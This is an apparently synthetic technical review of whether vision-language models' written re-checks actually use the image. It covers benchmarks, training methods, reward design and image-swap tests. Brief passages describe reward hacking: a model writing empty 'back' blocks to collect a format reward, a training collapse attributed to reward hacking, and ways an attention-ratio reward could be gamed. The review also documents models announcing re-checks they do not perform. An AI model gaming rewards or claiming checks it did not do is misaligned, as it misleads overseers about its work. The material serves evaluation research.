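# Making a vision-language model's re-check steps look at the image again, and testing whether they do

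## What it takes for a re-check to use the image

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input, such as photographs, charts, diagrams and scanned pages. Many newer ones write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, often including a re-check, a step in which the model goes back over an earlier observation or answer before committing to it. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give typical wording, such as "Let me double-check the image", and distinguish such sentences from those in which a model questions its own logic ("Wait, my earlier assumption might be wrong").

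A model can write that it is re-checking the image and then continue from the text it has already produced, without using the image. Researchers have tried prompting and training the model to return to the image it already has, feeding image data in again partway through its reasoning, giving it tools to crop and enlarge a region, and rewarding it for choosing the right region. Judging these methods requires some knowledge of how the models work and some care about what "using the image" means.

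### How a picture gets into the context

Most open vision-language models have three parts in sequence. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, these are a vision encoder, which turns small square patches of the image into vectors; a merger, which compresses each 2 × 2 block of those vectors into one; and a language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The merger's output vectors are the image tokens. Each covers 32 × 32 pixels, so an 896 × 896 image becomes 784 tokens, by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). The older Qwen2.5-VL uses smaller patches and gets 1,024 tokens from the same image. Other models produce a fixed number of image tokens. Google's Gemma 3, for example, pools 4,096 patch vectors into 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

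The image tokens then go into the context, the sequence the language model works from. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL treats them there like word vectors. The model writes one token at a time, and for each new token, every layer runs an operation called attention, which compares the current position with all earlier ones, gives them weights that sum to one, and mixes their contents in those proportions. Image tokens are among these earlier positions, so they are available at every step from the first word of reasoning to the final answer. They drop out only if the chain outgrows the context, which holds 256K tokens in Qwen3-VL. A few models use another layout. MOSS-VL, described in *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), keeps image tokens outside the text sequence and reaches them through separate attention layers, one in every four, but they are still available throughout.

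So a model that fails to re-check still has access to the image, but every sentence it writes adds positions that can take attention weight away from it. Jin and colleagues saw this weight shift from the image to the reasoning text as chains grew longer. The earlier text is also easier to use, because it states an observation outright, while the model would have to interpret the image tokens again. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) calls this a textual shortcut.

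### What a second look can add

Suppose a photograph of a harbour measures 4,000 × 3,000 pixels, and someone asks what colour the lifebuoy on the ferry's rail is. The lifebuoy is 48 pixels across. The system shrinks the photograph to 1,000 × 750 pixels before encoding it, to save computation. The lifebuoy is now 12 pixels across and fills about a seventh of the area that one image token covers, with rail and hull filling the rest.

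One kind of second look repeats the image tokens the model already has. The encoder returns the same vectors for the same pixels, so the copy contains no new information about the lifebuoy. However, the copy sits next to the sentence the model is writing and comes after the question and the reasoning, so the language model's layers can process it in light of both. They could not do this for an image placed before the question. Repeating the tokens may well help if the first encoding held the answer and the model failed to extract it, but it cannot recover detail that was lost when the image was shrunk.

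A crop can add detail if it comes from the original file. If a 400 × 300 region around the lifebuoy is cut out and enlarged to 1,000 × 750, the lifebuoy is 120 pixels across and covers the area of about fourteen tokens. The new information comes from the 48 × 48 pixels the lifebuoy has in the original, sixteen times as many as the 12 × 12 in the shrunken copy. The enlargement only spreads the original's pixels over more tokens. A crop from the shrunken copy would add no detail. A crop from the original would also add none if the model had already taken in the photograph at full size, though it might still help by removing the rest of the harbour.

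Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Divide, Conquer and Combine*, measured the loss by testing four models of the time on the same objects in larger and larger crops of very large photographs. Accuracy fell in all four as the crop grew, which they attributed to blurring from resizing. Giving the models a detailed written description of the relevant objects, with the answer left out, worked about as well as giving them the right region of the image. Since a good description can substitute for a clear view of the image, a correct answer does not show which of the two the model used.

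More image tokens do not rescue every question. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, ran 26 models on four high-resolution benchmarks at image sizes from 224 pixels to 8K, and fitted the error rate as

L = e + A/Nᵅ + B/Rᵝ

where N is the size of the language model, R the number of image tokens, and e a floor that neither can lower. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Error does fall as R grows. But in about 31% of cases, counting each question once per model series, average accuracy across all the settings stayed below 20%. The kind of question makes a large difference. For reading text and identifying objects the fitted floor is mostly close to zero, while for reasoning about scenes in aerial pictures it is 0.78. The lifebuoy question is of the sort where extra detail ought to pay.

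### V* and HR-Bench

Two benchmarks consist almost entirely of lifebuoy questions, and most of the evidence on re-checks comes from them. The first, from *V\** (Wu and Xie, 2023), uses 191 photographs averaging 2,246 × 1,582 pixels. Of its multiple-choice questions, 115 ask for an attribute of an object, such as its colour or material, and 76 ask how two objects are positioned relative to each other. Random guessing scores 36.0%, people score 99.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 55.0% in 2023. Wu and Xie's system, which searches for the object and adds a crop of it to the context, scored 75.4%. A comparable model that they trained on the same data without the search scored 45.0%.

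Scores have risen considerably since then. In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) list 71.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, 90.1% for the crop-and-zoom model they trained from it, and 95.7% for OpenAI's o3. The highest score leaves little room for improvement, and each of the 191 questions counts for about half a percentage point.

HR-Bench, which Wang and colleagues introduced, is harder. It has 200 questions on images of about 8K resolution, half about a single object and half about the relation between objects. The 4K version crops the same photographs around the objects in question, so the objects keep their pixels but fill more of the frame. The model answers each question once per answer option, with the options in rotated order, and the score is the average, which reduces the effect of lucky guesses. People scored 87%, and the best model of 2024 scored 63%. Zheng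 and colleagues' model scored 75.1% on the 4K version and 72.6% on the 8K version.

Both benchmarks use questions chosen to be hard to guess without finding the object. But they grade only the final answer, so a model loses no points for a re-check that did nothing.

### Where the wording comes from

Cold start is supervised training on example reasoning traces before reinforcement learning begins. The model learns to predict each next token of the trace, so it picks up the trace's format and phrasing. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used thousands of such examples for its text-only reasoning model R1. For vision-language models, the traces are often written by a model that never received the image. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, had GPT-4o caption each image, had R1 reason from the caption, and had a third model remove phrases such as references to the "caption".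 Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision*, had one text model reason over a description and another insert phrases like "check the image again". The prompt for inserting them required that readers believe the model is observing the image directly. In traces like these, "check the image again" doesn't record an act of looking, because the model that wrote it had no image.

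A student model trained on reasoning traces from a teacher that could not see the image can learn only where a re-check belongs in a paragraph. But the student has the image in context, so it may learn more than that. Luo and colleagues' final model beat its starting point by 7.0% on average over seven benchmarks, though they had also added training terms that reward attention to the image. Chen and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model got worse, with its average on six mathematics benchmarks falling from 31.8 to 21.3 after training on 55,000 traces full of reflective turns, which they call "pseudo aha moments". The reflective wording doesn't explain the whole drop, because training on 25,000 traces from a set that excluded such turns lowered the score to 21.6.

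Reinforcement learning usually comes next, most often with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question several times, and each complete run, including any tool calls and the final answer, is a rollout. Each rollout gets a reward, and its advantage is that reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are right and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right rollouts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all the rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as *RePO* (2025) points out. Zheng and colleagues therefore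 removed questions that their starting model always or never got right. In basic GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so an idle "let me check the image again" in a right rollout is reinforced as much as the step that found the answer.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. DeepSeek-AI chose one for R1's forerunner, added an equally weighted reward for correct formatting, and deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained. If looking at the image again makes a correct answer more likely, rollouts that do so will be more common among the correct ones, and training should reinforce the behavior without anyone labelling individual steps. But a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful reading. A re-check that has no effect on the answer also appears in correct and incorrect rollouts alike, so on average the reward neither strengthens nor discourages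 it. Empty re-checks from the cold start can therefore survive reinforcement learning.

### Four claims about one re-check

In the harbour example, suppose the lifebuoy is white, but the model first writes that it is orange because most lifebuoys are. In one continuation, the model writes that it will check the image again, then that the lifebuoy is indeed orange. In another, it asks for a crop of the rail, receives the enlarged region, writes that the lifebuoy is white and changes its answer. These continuations are easy to tell apart because the first gives the wrong colour.

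Now suppose the lifebuoy is orange. Both continuations end in "orange" and are marked correct, but the one with the crop may have taken its answer from the first line and ignored the crop. To find out, someone has to make the lifebuoy green in the image, keep everything the model wrote before the re-check, and see whether the answer changes. This tests visual dependence, the degree to which a step or an answer would change if the image content it relies on were different. Papers on the subject often offer evidence only for a weaker property.

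The weakest claim about a re-check is that its text mentions the image. Anyone can confirm this by reading the transcript, but it is very little evidence that the model used the image. When Jin and colleagues hid the crucial part of a picture behind a mosaic, reasoning models wrote more sentences about re-examining the picture but still seldom declined to answer.

A stronger claim is that attention to the image rises. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) reports that its trained model's attention to the image rises sharply at the words "Let's check the image again", and sensibly includes a separate measure of visual dependency. Across ten models, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and a score that divides attention on image tokens by attention on the system prompt. But those models differ in many ways besides attention, and the score is measured over the user's part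 of the context, which leaves open what happens at a re-check. Better evidence comes from their intervention on finished models, in which they increased the weight on image tokens, reduced the weight on the system prompt, and gained 1–2%. That is a small effect, and extra weight on the image as a whole may not fall on the object being re-checked, such as the lifebuoy.

A crop allows a more definite check, because researchers can compare the model's box with a hand-drawn one to see whether the crop shows the right object. But even when the ring is in the middle of the crop, the model may take the word "orange" from a line written earlier rather than from the image.

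All three of these claims can be true of a model that still answers "orange" when the ring is green. Visual dependence rules that out, but it does not guarantee a correct answer, since a model that mistakes the green ring for blue has still used the picture. It also matters which step depends on the image. If the answer depends on the image only through the first observation, the re-check adds nothing, yet giving the model a different image from the start would still change the answer and make the re-check look useful. A test of the re-check therefore has to change the image after the model has written its first observation. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) swaps the image after the model has written its reasoning, then prompts it to reflect. In the paper's example, the model says it will re-examine the figure, misses the swap, and gives an answer based on its reasoning about the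 old image.

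## How much a model's written re-checks already use the image

Unless we measure how much a model's re-checks depend on the image before training, we can't tell afterward whether training changed the model's use of the image or only the wording of its re-checks. Reading transcripts is the easiest way to start. Recording attention requires access to the model's internals. Altering the image in the middle of an answer takes the most work, but it most directly tests whether the re-checks depend on the image.

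### Where re-checks occur in the chain

Jin and colleagues split each chain of reasoning into ten segments of equal token length and had GPT-4.1 mark each one for reflection on the image (visual reflection) and on the model's own logic (verbal reflection). In reasoning models such as QVQ-72B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba, verbal reflection peaks about halfway through, while visual reflection declines steadily from the start. Non-reasoning models such as Qwen2.5-VL-32B show noticeably less of both. Jin and colleagues conclude that current models are fairly good at verbal reflection but do not keep returning to the image.

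The labels probably produce some of that decline. GPT-4.1 was instructed to count plain description as visual reflection too, such as "There seems to be a red circle next to the box." A model that describes the picture first and reasons afterwards would therefore show a decline even if it never re-checked anything. *Reflect to Inform*, a 2026 paper, uses a stricter rule. Its judge model counts a reflection only if it is an attempt to inspect the image again and yields new, relevant information from it. This excludes first descriptions and announcements of a re-check that add nothing. But a label based on the text can't show where the new information came from, and the model may have made it up.

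Whether looking at the image again helps can also depend on the type of error. When Jin and colleagues sorted failed reasoning chains by cause, over 80% of the errors on logic puzzles were in reasoning about visual information, which they define as perceiving the picture correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Looking again might not help with those errors. On two tasks that depend more on perception, writing out the reasoning lowered average scores compared with answering directly, by 4.6% for locating objects and 4.8% for counting them. It raised average scores by 6.1% for mathematics.

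Extra rounds of checking can make a model less accurate. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) had models reason once and then refine that reasoning over further rounds. On RealWorldQA, a benchmark on spatial understanding of real scenes, all seven Qwen models scored lower after refining than before. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B from 72.0% to 68.6%.

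### Attention to the image over a long answer

The usual measure of attention is the share of weight that a newly written token places on the image:

Ω(t) = (1/H) Σₕ Σⱼ Aₜʰ(j)

Here H is the number of attention heads (the parallel attention operations within one layer), j runs over the image tokens, and Aₜʰ(j) is the weight that head h gives to image token j while the model writes token t. The result lies between 0 and 1. In *Remember-R1*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compute it in the model's final layer, average it separately over a stretch at the start of the answer and a stretch at the end, and treat the drop between the two averages as a measure of "visual forgetting". They call attention a proxy for reliance on the image.

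Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, reported early on that QVQ-72B-Preview's attention to the image had largely faded after about 20% of the answer. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, found the same decline in eight newer models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families, tested on four benchmarks. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then fell steadily, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. The decline also appeared when they took the highest value from any layer and head instead of the average. Throughout the answer, attention to the image was concentrated in the middle layers and weak in the last ones, so a final-layer measure like the one in *Remember-R1* captures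 little of it.

The share of attention on the image falls partly because the context gets longer. If a context holds 1,000 image tokens and 100 question tokens, and the model spreads its attention evenly, the image gets 91% of the weight at the first token of the answer and 32% after 2,000 tokens, even though the model's use of the image hasn't changed. Real attention is far from even, but the same dilution applies. For a re-check, a rise or fall in attention to the image relative to the tokens just before it is therefore more informative than the decline over the whole answer.

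### Taking the image away partway through

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the later reasoning needed the image. They used MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics questions about figures and charts, and first dropped the 30.9% of questions that QVQ-72B-Preview could answer without the image. They then divided each answer into eight parts, kept the first few parts as text, removed the image and let the model finish. The model scored 40.9 when they removed the image halfway through and 43.1 when they kept it throughout. Removing it early lowered the score by about 20%.

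Sammani and Deligiannis ran a similar test on their newer models and found that they could drop up to 59% of the prompt's tokens during generation with very little loss of accuracy. However, their method removes less than Sun and colleagues' does. A language model stores intermediate vectors for every token it has processed, and later tokens attend to those vectors. Sammani and Deligiannis deleted the image tokens' vectors but kept those of the text, which the model had computed while the image was present. The text vectors can carry visual information that the words don't state.

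*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that Qwen2.5-VL-32B depends less on attending to the image late in an answer if the question's tokens could attend to it earlier. The researchers gave the model the same 64-token opening of an answer with and without that earlier access, then blocked all attention to the image from the next token on. Accuracy fell by 6 percentage points when the question's tokens had been able to attend to the image, and by 14 when they had not.

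The image may matter less later simply because the model has already written down what it needs. Osaka and colleagues tested this with computer-generated scenes in which the model had to count objects of a given colour in one quadrant. Blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy when done before the model had written any of the relevant colours, but had no observed effect once the model had written enough of them to determine the count. When they replaced the stored image vectors with those of a scene that had a different correct count, answers shifted toward the new count if the replacement came before the model wrote the colours, but not if it came after.

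For most steps in a chain, this is reasonable behavior. If the model has correctly written that the lifebuoy is orange, it doesn't need to look again to work out what follows. But a re-check is meant to catch wrong observations, and it comes after the observation, when the image has the least influence on the answer. Removing the image doesn't reliably show whether the model would have consulted it, because a correct observation makes the image unnecessary either way.

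### Swapping the image at the re-check

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* tests re-checks by swapping the picture so that it conflicts with the text. It uses 800 pairs of near-identical pictures from mathematics and expert-knowledge benchmarks. The pictures in each pair differ in a detail that changes the correct answer. The test adds a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the figure again" to the model's reasoning, then recomputes the whole context with the other picture. No vectors from the first picture remain, so the model has full access to the new one.

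All 15 open models lost accuracy when the picture was swapped. The largest, Qwen3-VL-235B in its "thinking" version (trained to write long reasoning), scored 88.8% and 84.4% on the two sets of pictures when given each picture alone, but 34.1% after a swap. The ordinary "instruct" version scored 61.3% after a swap. So the re-checks do use the image some of the time, though a few of those correct answers may be luck. Swapping at re-checks that the thinking model had written itself gave a similar score, 35.3%, so the appended sentence did not cause the drop.

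The thinking model scored much lower when more of its earlier reasoning was in the context. On the MathVista pictures, it scored 93.5% with none of that reasoning, 75.0% with the first quarter, 53.5% with half and 29.5% with all of it. But length alone can't explain why it fails to read the new picture. When a user's message told the model to check the image again, with the same reasoning still in the context, its average over all the pictures rose from 34.1% to 85.4%.

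A swap puts a model in much the same position as a misreading does, with text that states one thing and an image that shows another. That makes the test relevant to normal use, even though the image never changes partway through the reasoning there. A misreading may be even harder to catch, since a model that mistook a white ring for an orange one could easily do so again.

### Why attention is weak evidence

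A large attention weight on an image token has little effect if the token's vector holds nothing relevant or if later layers don't use what it contributes. Image information can also reach the answer indirectly. In Osaka and colleagues' counting tasks, when the model answered without reasoning, blocking attention from the answer to the image had no observed effect, but blocking it from the question to the image lowered accuracy. The question's tokens already contained the image information needed for the answer. As Osaka and colleagues point out, a drop in attention to the image does not imply that blocking that attention would reduce accuracy any less.

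The swap experiments provide a more direct comparison for re-checks. In one middle layer of Qwen3-VL-8B's thinking version, average attention to the image nearly doubled after the self-written re-check, from 2.54 to 4.98 on the paper's scale, but the model still answered only 36.6% of the swapped questions correctly. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* attributes the failure to too little attention, since a user's instruction produces a larger increase. Part of that difference arises because attention is lower before the instruction than before the self-written re-check. In the 235B thinking model, attention after the instruction was 18% to 29% higher than after the self-written re-check in three of the four layers measured, and practically equal in the fourth (1.21 against 1.20). Accuracy was two and a half times as high with the instruction, and the amount of attention seems unlikely to explain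 a gap that large.

When the researchers doubled the attention weights on image tokens after the swap, the 8B thinking model's score rose from 36.6% to 54.8%, recovering a little under half of the drop the swap had caused. Because this test changed the attention directly, it is good evidence that more attention to the image can help, and much stronger evidence than a high attention value observed in an unaltered model.

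A heat map of attention over the picture also doesn't reliably show where the model got its information. *Where To Look?* (2026) corrupted images to trace which image tokens affected the output, and found that the tokens with strong effects did not consistently lie on the object the question asked about. One likely reason is that the vision encoder mixes information between patches, so the lifebuoy's colour may end up partly in tokens that cover the hull. The location of the attention therefore doesn't prove whether the model read the lifebuoy's colour. Training can also make attention a less useful measure. *Remember-R1* rewards a model for keeping attention on the image late in its answer, so high late attention after this training mainly shows that the reward worked.

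### A baseline test for one model

A test of the starting model needs open weights, a few hundred questions that each turn on one visible detail, and some image editing.

1. Run the model on the questions and collect the answers that contain a re-check. These are common: *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* found reflective phrases in 93% and 97% of the answers from two thinking models.
2. Label each re-check by whether it only announces a look, repeats the earlier observation, or reports something new about the image. Have a person verify a sample of the labels.
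3. Make a second version of each picture, equal in size, with only the relevant detail changed, such as a green lifebuoy in place of an orange one. Ask the question about the edited picture from scratch, and discard pairs where the model gets either version wrong.
4. Cut each answer just before the re-check. Recompute the context with the original picture, with the edited one and with none, add the sentence that announces the re-check, and let the model continue from there.
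5. Compare what each continuation reports about the detail, and then its final answer.

Tests need both to block a route and to put different content through it. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that blocking a route shows how much a model degrades without it, but not whether the model normally uses it. Changing the content tests whether the model normally uses the route.

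| Image removed | Detail changed | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays the same | Answer follows the new picture | The re-check reads the image, but here the earlier text was enough |
| Answer changes | Answer follows the new picture | The re-check reads the image and the answer needs it |
| Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same | The model continues from its own text |
| Answer changes | Answer stays the same | The missing image disrupted the model, with no sign that it read the detail |

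Sometimes the continuation will report a green lifebuoy and still answer "orange". Only the observation then depends on the image, so the observation and the answer need separate scores. Continuations also vary by chance, so the run with the original picture should be repeated to measure how often the answer changes without an edit. Editing an irrelevant part of the picture, such as the colour of a distant crane, tests whether any edit at all can change the answer. With 200 re-checks, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

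The last control repeats the swap without the sentence that announces the re-check. If the answer follows the green lifebuoy just as often, the sentence doesn't change how much the model uses the image at that point.

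## Prompting and training a model to look back without new image input

A look-back is a re-check that returns to the image already in the context, with no new image input. It needs no tools and no change to how the model takes in images, so it is the easiest design to try. It can't recover detail lost before encoding, such as the colour of a lifebuoy that blurred into the rail when the image was shrunk. But in the swap tests, models failed at re-checks on pictures they could read well when they started fresh, and training might fix that.

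Three methods train a model to look back without new image input: Look-Back (July 2025), Visual Re-Examination (March 2026, from *Reflect to Inform*), and the method behind the model Reflection-V (September 2025, from *Look Again, Think Slowly*). All three work mainly with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, first training it on examples of re-checks (the cold start) and then continuing with GRPO. They differ in where the examples come from and in what the rewards measure.

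### Asking for a check in the prompt

Look-Back began as a prompt that tells the model to reason first, verify that reasoning against the image inside a block marked with "back" tags, and then give its final answer. In the version called Semantic-back, the block interrupts the reasoning, so the model checks an intermediate step and then continues. In Solution-back, the model finishes a draft solution, checks it against the image and then rethinks it. With the harbour photograph, a model using Semantic-back could check the lifebuoy's colour soon after writing it down, while one using Solution-back would check it only after drafting a solution.

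Before any training, this prompt got the model to write the block 62.48% of the time, and its average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.29 to 50.33. Look-Back also reports that attention returned to the image late in the reasoning, and concludes that the model could already refocus on the image and only needed guidance. The two-point gain is weak evidence for that, because rechecking a solution can catch an arithmetic error without using the image.

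Removing the reference to the image while keeping everything else the same helps show what the wording contributes. *Recompute or Reuse?* reports such a control for four Qwen3-VL models in a swap test, replacing the sentence that announces the re-check with a neutral continuation. The share of answers that matched the new image changed by at most 0.8 percentage points. One sentence is a weaker prompt than a whole required block, but the result suggests that the words alone have very little effect in a model without look-back training.

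### Where the example checks come from

For the cold start, Look-Back had OpenAI's o4-mini insert the checks into solutions that the model itself had written. This gave about 4,000 examples for Semantic-back and 10,000 for Solution-back. An earlier attempt using solutions written by GPT-4o made the trained model worse. o4-mini received the correct answer and, unlike the text-only teachers described earlier, the picture. It added a short confirmation to correct solutions. In wrong ones, it had to find the error, explain it by reference to the picture and repair what followed.

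When a check is written with the answer already known, its reasoning can be built backwards from that answer, and a model trained on such checks may learn to change its verdict without learning what to look for. One of the developers' own sample outputs seems to show this. Asked whether a photograph shows a particular church in the Czech town of Jihlava, the trained model describes a small white church with a dark roof and a bell tower in its draft and answers no. In its check, it describes a small, simple church with a dark roof and a single bell tower and answers yes. Yes is correct, but the check adds almost no detail to the draft. In a more convincing sample, the model reports no birds on a pavement in its draft, then reports a small one near some steps in its check.

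Reflection-V's examples come from conversations between two models. The prompt told QwQ-32B, a text-only reasoning model, that it couldn't see the image and should ask an expert for what it needed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had the image, replied to each request with a short description. QwQ then tried to answer the question, and if its answer was wrong, another round began. The researchers threw out questions that QwQ solved after a single round, since those contained no second look. A language model then rewrote the remaining conversations as continuous reasoning, using a prompt that suggested connecting phrases such as "Let's check the image again."

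Where that phrase joins two rounds, real information from the picture follows it, unlike in the caption-based traces. But QwQ requests this information because it never receives the picture, so it has no misreading of its own to correct. The examples therefore probably teach a model to look up missing details more than to recheck an observation it has already made.

Visual Re-Examination uses no outside teacher for its examples. The model answers each question eight times, which sorts the questions into those it always gets right, sometimes gets right and never gets right. The researchers set the last group aside. For the others, they feed the model's first reasoning back to it with the image and ask for a reflection of one of three kinds:

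- After reasoning on a question the model always gets right, it looks for supporting details it had left out.
- After a wrong attempt at a question it sometimes gets right, it looks for the misreading and corrects it.
- After a right attempt at such a question, it verifies the numbers, text and positions it relied on.

Only the results that end in the correct answer are kept, about 80,000 in all. The model never sees the answer while it writes, but the choice of prompt reveals whether the earlier attempt was wrong. The prompt for wrong attempts warns that the earlier reasoning may contain hallucinations or logical errors, and on a question with two options, that is nearly as informative as the answer itself.

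*Look Again, Think Slowly* has the best evidence that the source of the examples matters. When the researchers replaced the two-model conversations with caption-based reasoning on the same source material, the 7B model's average over five benchmarks fell from 56.4 to 52.2, slightly below the 52.6 it scored with no cold start.

### What the rewards measure

Look-Back adds a format reward, with a weight of 0.1, to the usual reward for a correct answer. The format reward is 1.0, 0.667 or 0, depending on how well the output follows the required structure. It rewards the presence of the block, regardless of what the block contains or whether the model looked at the image again. A stronger model fills the block with text, but when the developers tried the method on the older Qwen2-VL, it learned to get the reward by writing an empty block. They suspect that Qwen2-VL lacked the ability to reflect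 on images in the first place.

The low weight offers less protection than it seems to, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the weight cancels out. Suppose all 12 rollouts on a question are right, but only nine have the full format and the other three get no format reward. Each of the nine gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the three gets −1.73, the same as with a weight of 1.0. On such questions, training reinforces the block as strongly as it reinforces correct answers elsewhere. Once every rollout contains the block, the format reward has no effect, and only the outcome reward can favour one check over another.

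Visual Re-Examination tries to reward the content. Empty or meaningless reflections get a format penalty of −2, and a separate reflection reward goes to rollouts that pass an information-gain criterion, the rule described earlier that a reflection must yield new, relevant information from the image. The total is

R = 0.4 · R_format + 0.6 · R_accuracy + 0.4 · R_reflection

where the last two terms are 0 or 1. With the format in order, a right answer with an idle reflection earns 0.6, a wrong answer with an informative reflection earns 0.4, and a right answer with an informative reflection earns 1.0.

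Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model, judges the reflections and awards the reflection reward, and its prompt states that it cannot see the image. A reflection that reports a ship's name painted on the lifebuoy can therefore pass even when there is no name. The accuracy reward discourages invented details that lead to wrong answers, but not those that don't affect the answer. *Reflect to Inform* also found that accuracy peaked after about 100 training steps and collapsed after 150, which it attributes to reward hacking. The researchers stopped training at 100 steps.

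Reflection-V gives correct answers an extra reward equal to the attention to image tokens in the second half of the response divided by the attention to them in the first half. This reward has a weight of 0.5, against 1 for accuracy and 0.1 for format. Wrong answers don't receive it, so a model can't earn it by attending to the image without answering correctly.

However, a model can raise the ratio by attending less to the image early on, without attending to it more later. If attention to the image is 0.10 in the first half and 0.04 in the second, the ratio is 0.4 and adds 0.2 to the reward. If the model halves its early attention to 0.05 and changes nothing later, the ratio becomes 0.8 and adds 0.4. Shorter responses should also score better, since they leave less text to dilute the image's share of attention. And the reward uses the last layer, where Sammani and Deligiannis found little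 attention to the image in newer models.

### How much of the gain comes from looking back

Look-Back's developers also trained the same starting model with plain GRPO, so readers can separate the effect of looking back from that of reinforcement learning in general. The mathematics column averages five benchmarks, and the perception column averages three. Where the Semantic-back and Solution-back scores differ, the Semantic-back score is listed first.

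| Training | Mathematics | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 74.2 |
| Plain GRPO | 53.9 | 77.5 |
| Look-Back cold start only | 45.9 / 43.0 | 71.0 / 74.2 |
| Look-Back GRPO without cold start | 54.9 / 55.2 | 78.5 / 78.1 |
| Both Look-Back stages | 55.5 / 56.4 | 79.6 / 78.3 |

Look-Back's reported average score in mathematics rises from 48.5 to 55.5 with the block in mid-reasoning, or to 56.4 with the block after a draft. But the starting model's five listed scores average 49.5, so the gain is 6.0 or 6.9 points. Plain GRPO accounts for 4.4 of those points, and Look-Back adds the other 1.6 or 2.5. Part of that addition comes from the o4-mini examples, which the plain GRPO run didn't have. Without them, the "back" prompt and the format reward add 1.0 or 1.3 points.

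Differences of that size are hard to interpret. When the developers varied the reflection rate of the Semantic-back examples from 10% to 90%, the mathematics average moved between 54.1 and 55.6 with no steady trend. All five settings beat plain GRPO, the lowest by 0.2 points, so a small benefit is likely. That benefit may not come from the picture, since the block also gives the model a second attempt at the problem. A run that rewarded a block for checking the reasoning, with no mention of the image, would help distinguish these two explanations.

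On its own, the cold start, which taught the model to write checks in the right place, lowered mathematics scores by 3.6 points for Semantic-back and 6.5 for Solution-back. The full training improved perception scores even though all the training problems were mathematical, and Semantic-back improved them most. The developers suggest that an early check confirms visual details in time to be useful.

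Reflection-V reports larger gains. Its 7B version scored 61.3% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, up from 54.3% for the starting model. On MathVista, it scored 73.3%, up from 68.2%. The attention reward contributed little to these gains. Removing it lowered the average over five benchmarks by 1.2 points, while removing the cold start lowered it by 3.8.

On the larger InternVL3-14B, the full method scored between 1.2 and 2.2 points higher than GRPO with only text-based rewards on four benchmarks, and 4.7 points higher on the fifth, M3CoT, which tests multi-step reasoning in several subjects. Nearly a third of the cold-start data and about a fifth of the reinforcement learning data came from M3CoT's training questions, so the larger gain there may partly reflect practice on similar questions.

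Visual Re-Examination is the only one of the three whose own tests include V*. Its score rose from 76.4% to 80.1% after the cold start and to 83.8% after reinforcement learning. One table reports 84.3% after a further round of supervised training on hard questions that the improved model could solve, but the main results give 83.8% for the finished model, a difference of one answer out of 191. On mathematics, the method gained 3.0 points on MathVista and 3.9 on MathVerse.

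It is unclear how much of this is due to the reflections. About 20,000 of the 60,000 questions used for reinforcement learning came from Wu and Xie's V* data, so the model had practised questions of this kind. The ablation adds training stages one at a time, but it doesn't include a model trained on the same questions with only an accuracy reward. For comparison, *Reflect to Inform* also tested Semantic-back on V* and measured 79.6%, 3.2 points above the starting model, after training only on mathematics problems.

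The paper also reports that the finished model solved 68.1% of the training questions that the cold-start model had failed every time, counting a question as solved if at least one of several attempts was right. It presents this as proof that the model had not just memorised reasoning formats. But the cold-start model would also have solved some of those questions on a fresh set of attempts, and the finished model had trained on material from the same pool.

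### Whether the trained checks depend on the image

Look-Back's evidence is accuracy, attention curves and sample outputs. The curves show attention to the image spiking late in the reasoning, sometimes more than once, while plain GRPO shows no such spikes. But the swap tests showed that attention can nearly double at a re-check while the answer still follows the old text.

A model's final answer can be only loosely connected to its check. In one sample output, the model first computes an arc of 58° in a geometry problem. When checking, it refers to the diagram, changes another arc in the calculation from 60° to 104°, and recomputes its answer as 14°. It then picks the option for 44°, which is correct but doesn't follow from either calculation. This look-back counts as successful when scored only on accuracy.

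Of the three, Reflection-V comes closest to testing visual dependence. At various points in a response, the researchers removed the image tokens and compared the model's probabilities for the next token with and without them, using the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ) / √2

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Over the response, it declined more slowly for Reflection-V than for the starting model or OpenVLThinker-7B, another reasoning model trained from the same starting model. The distance is more informative than the attention curves, which the reward had raised directly, because it measures an effect on the model's output.

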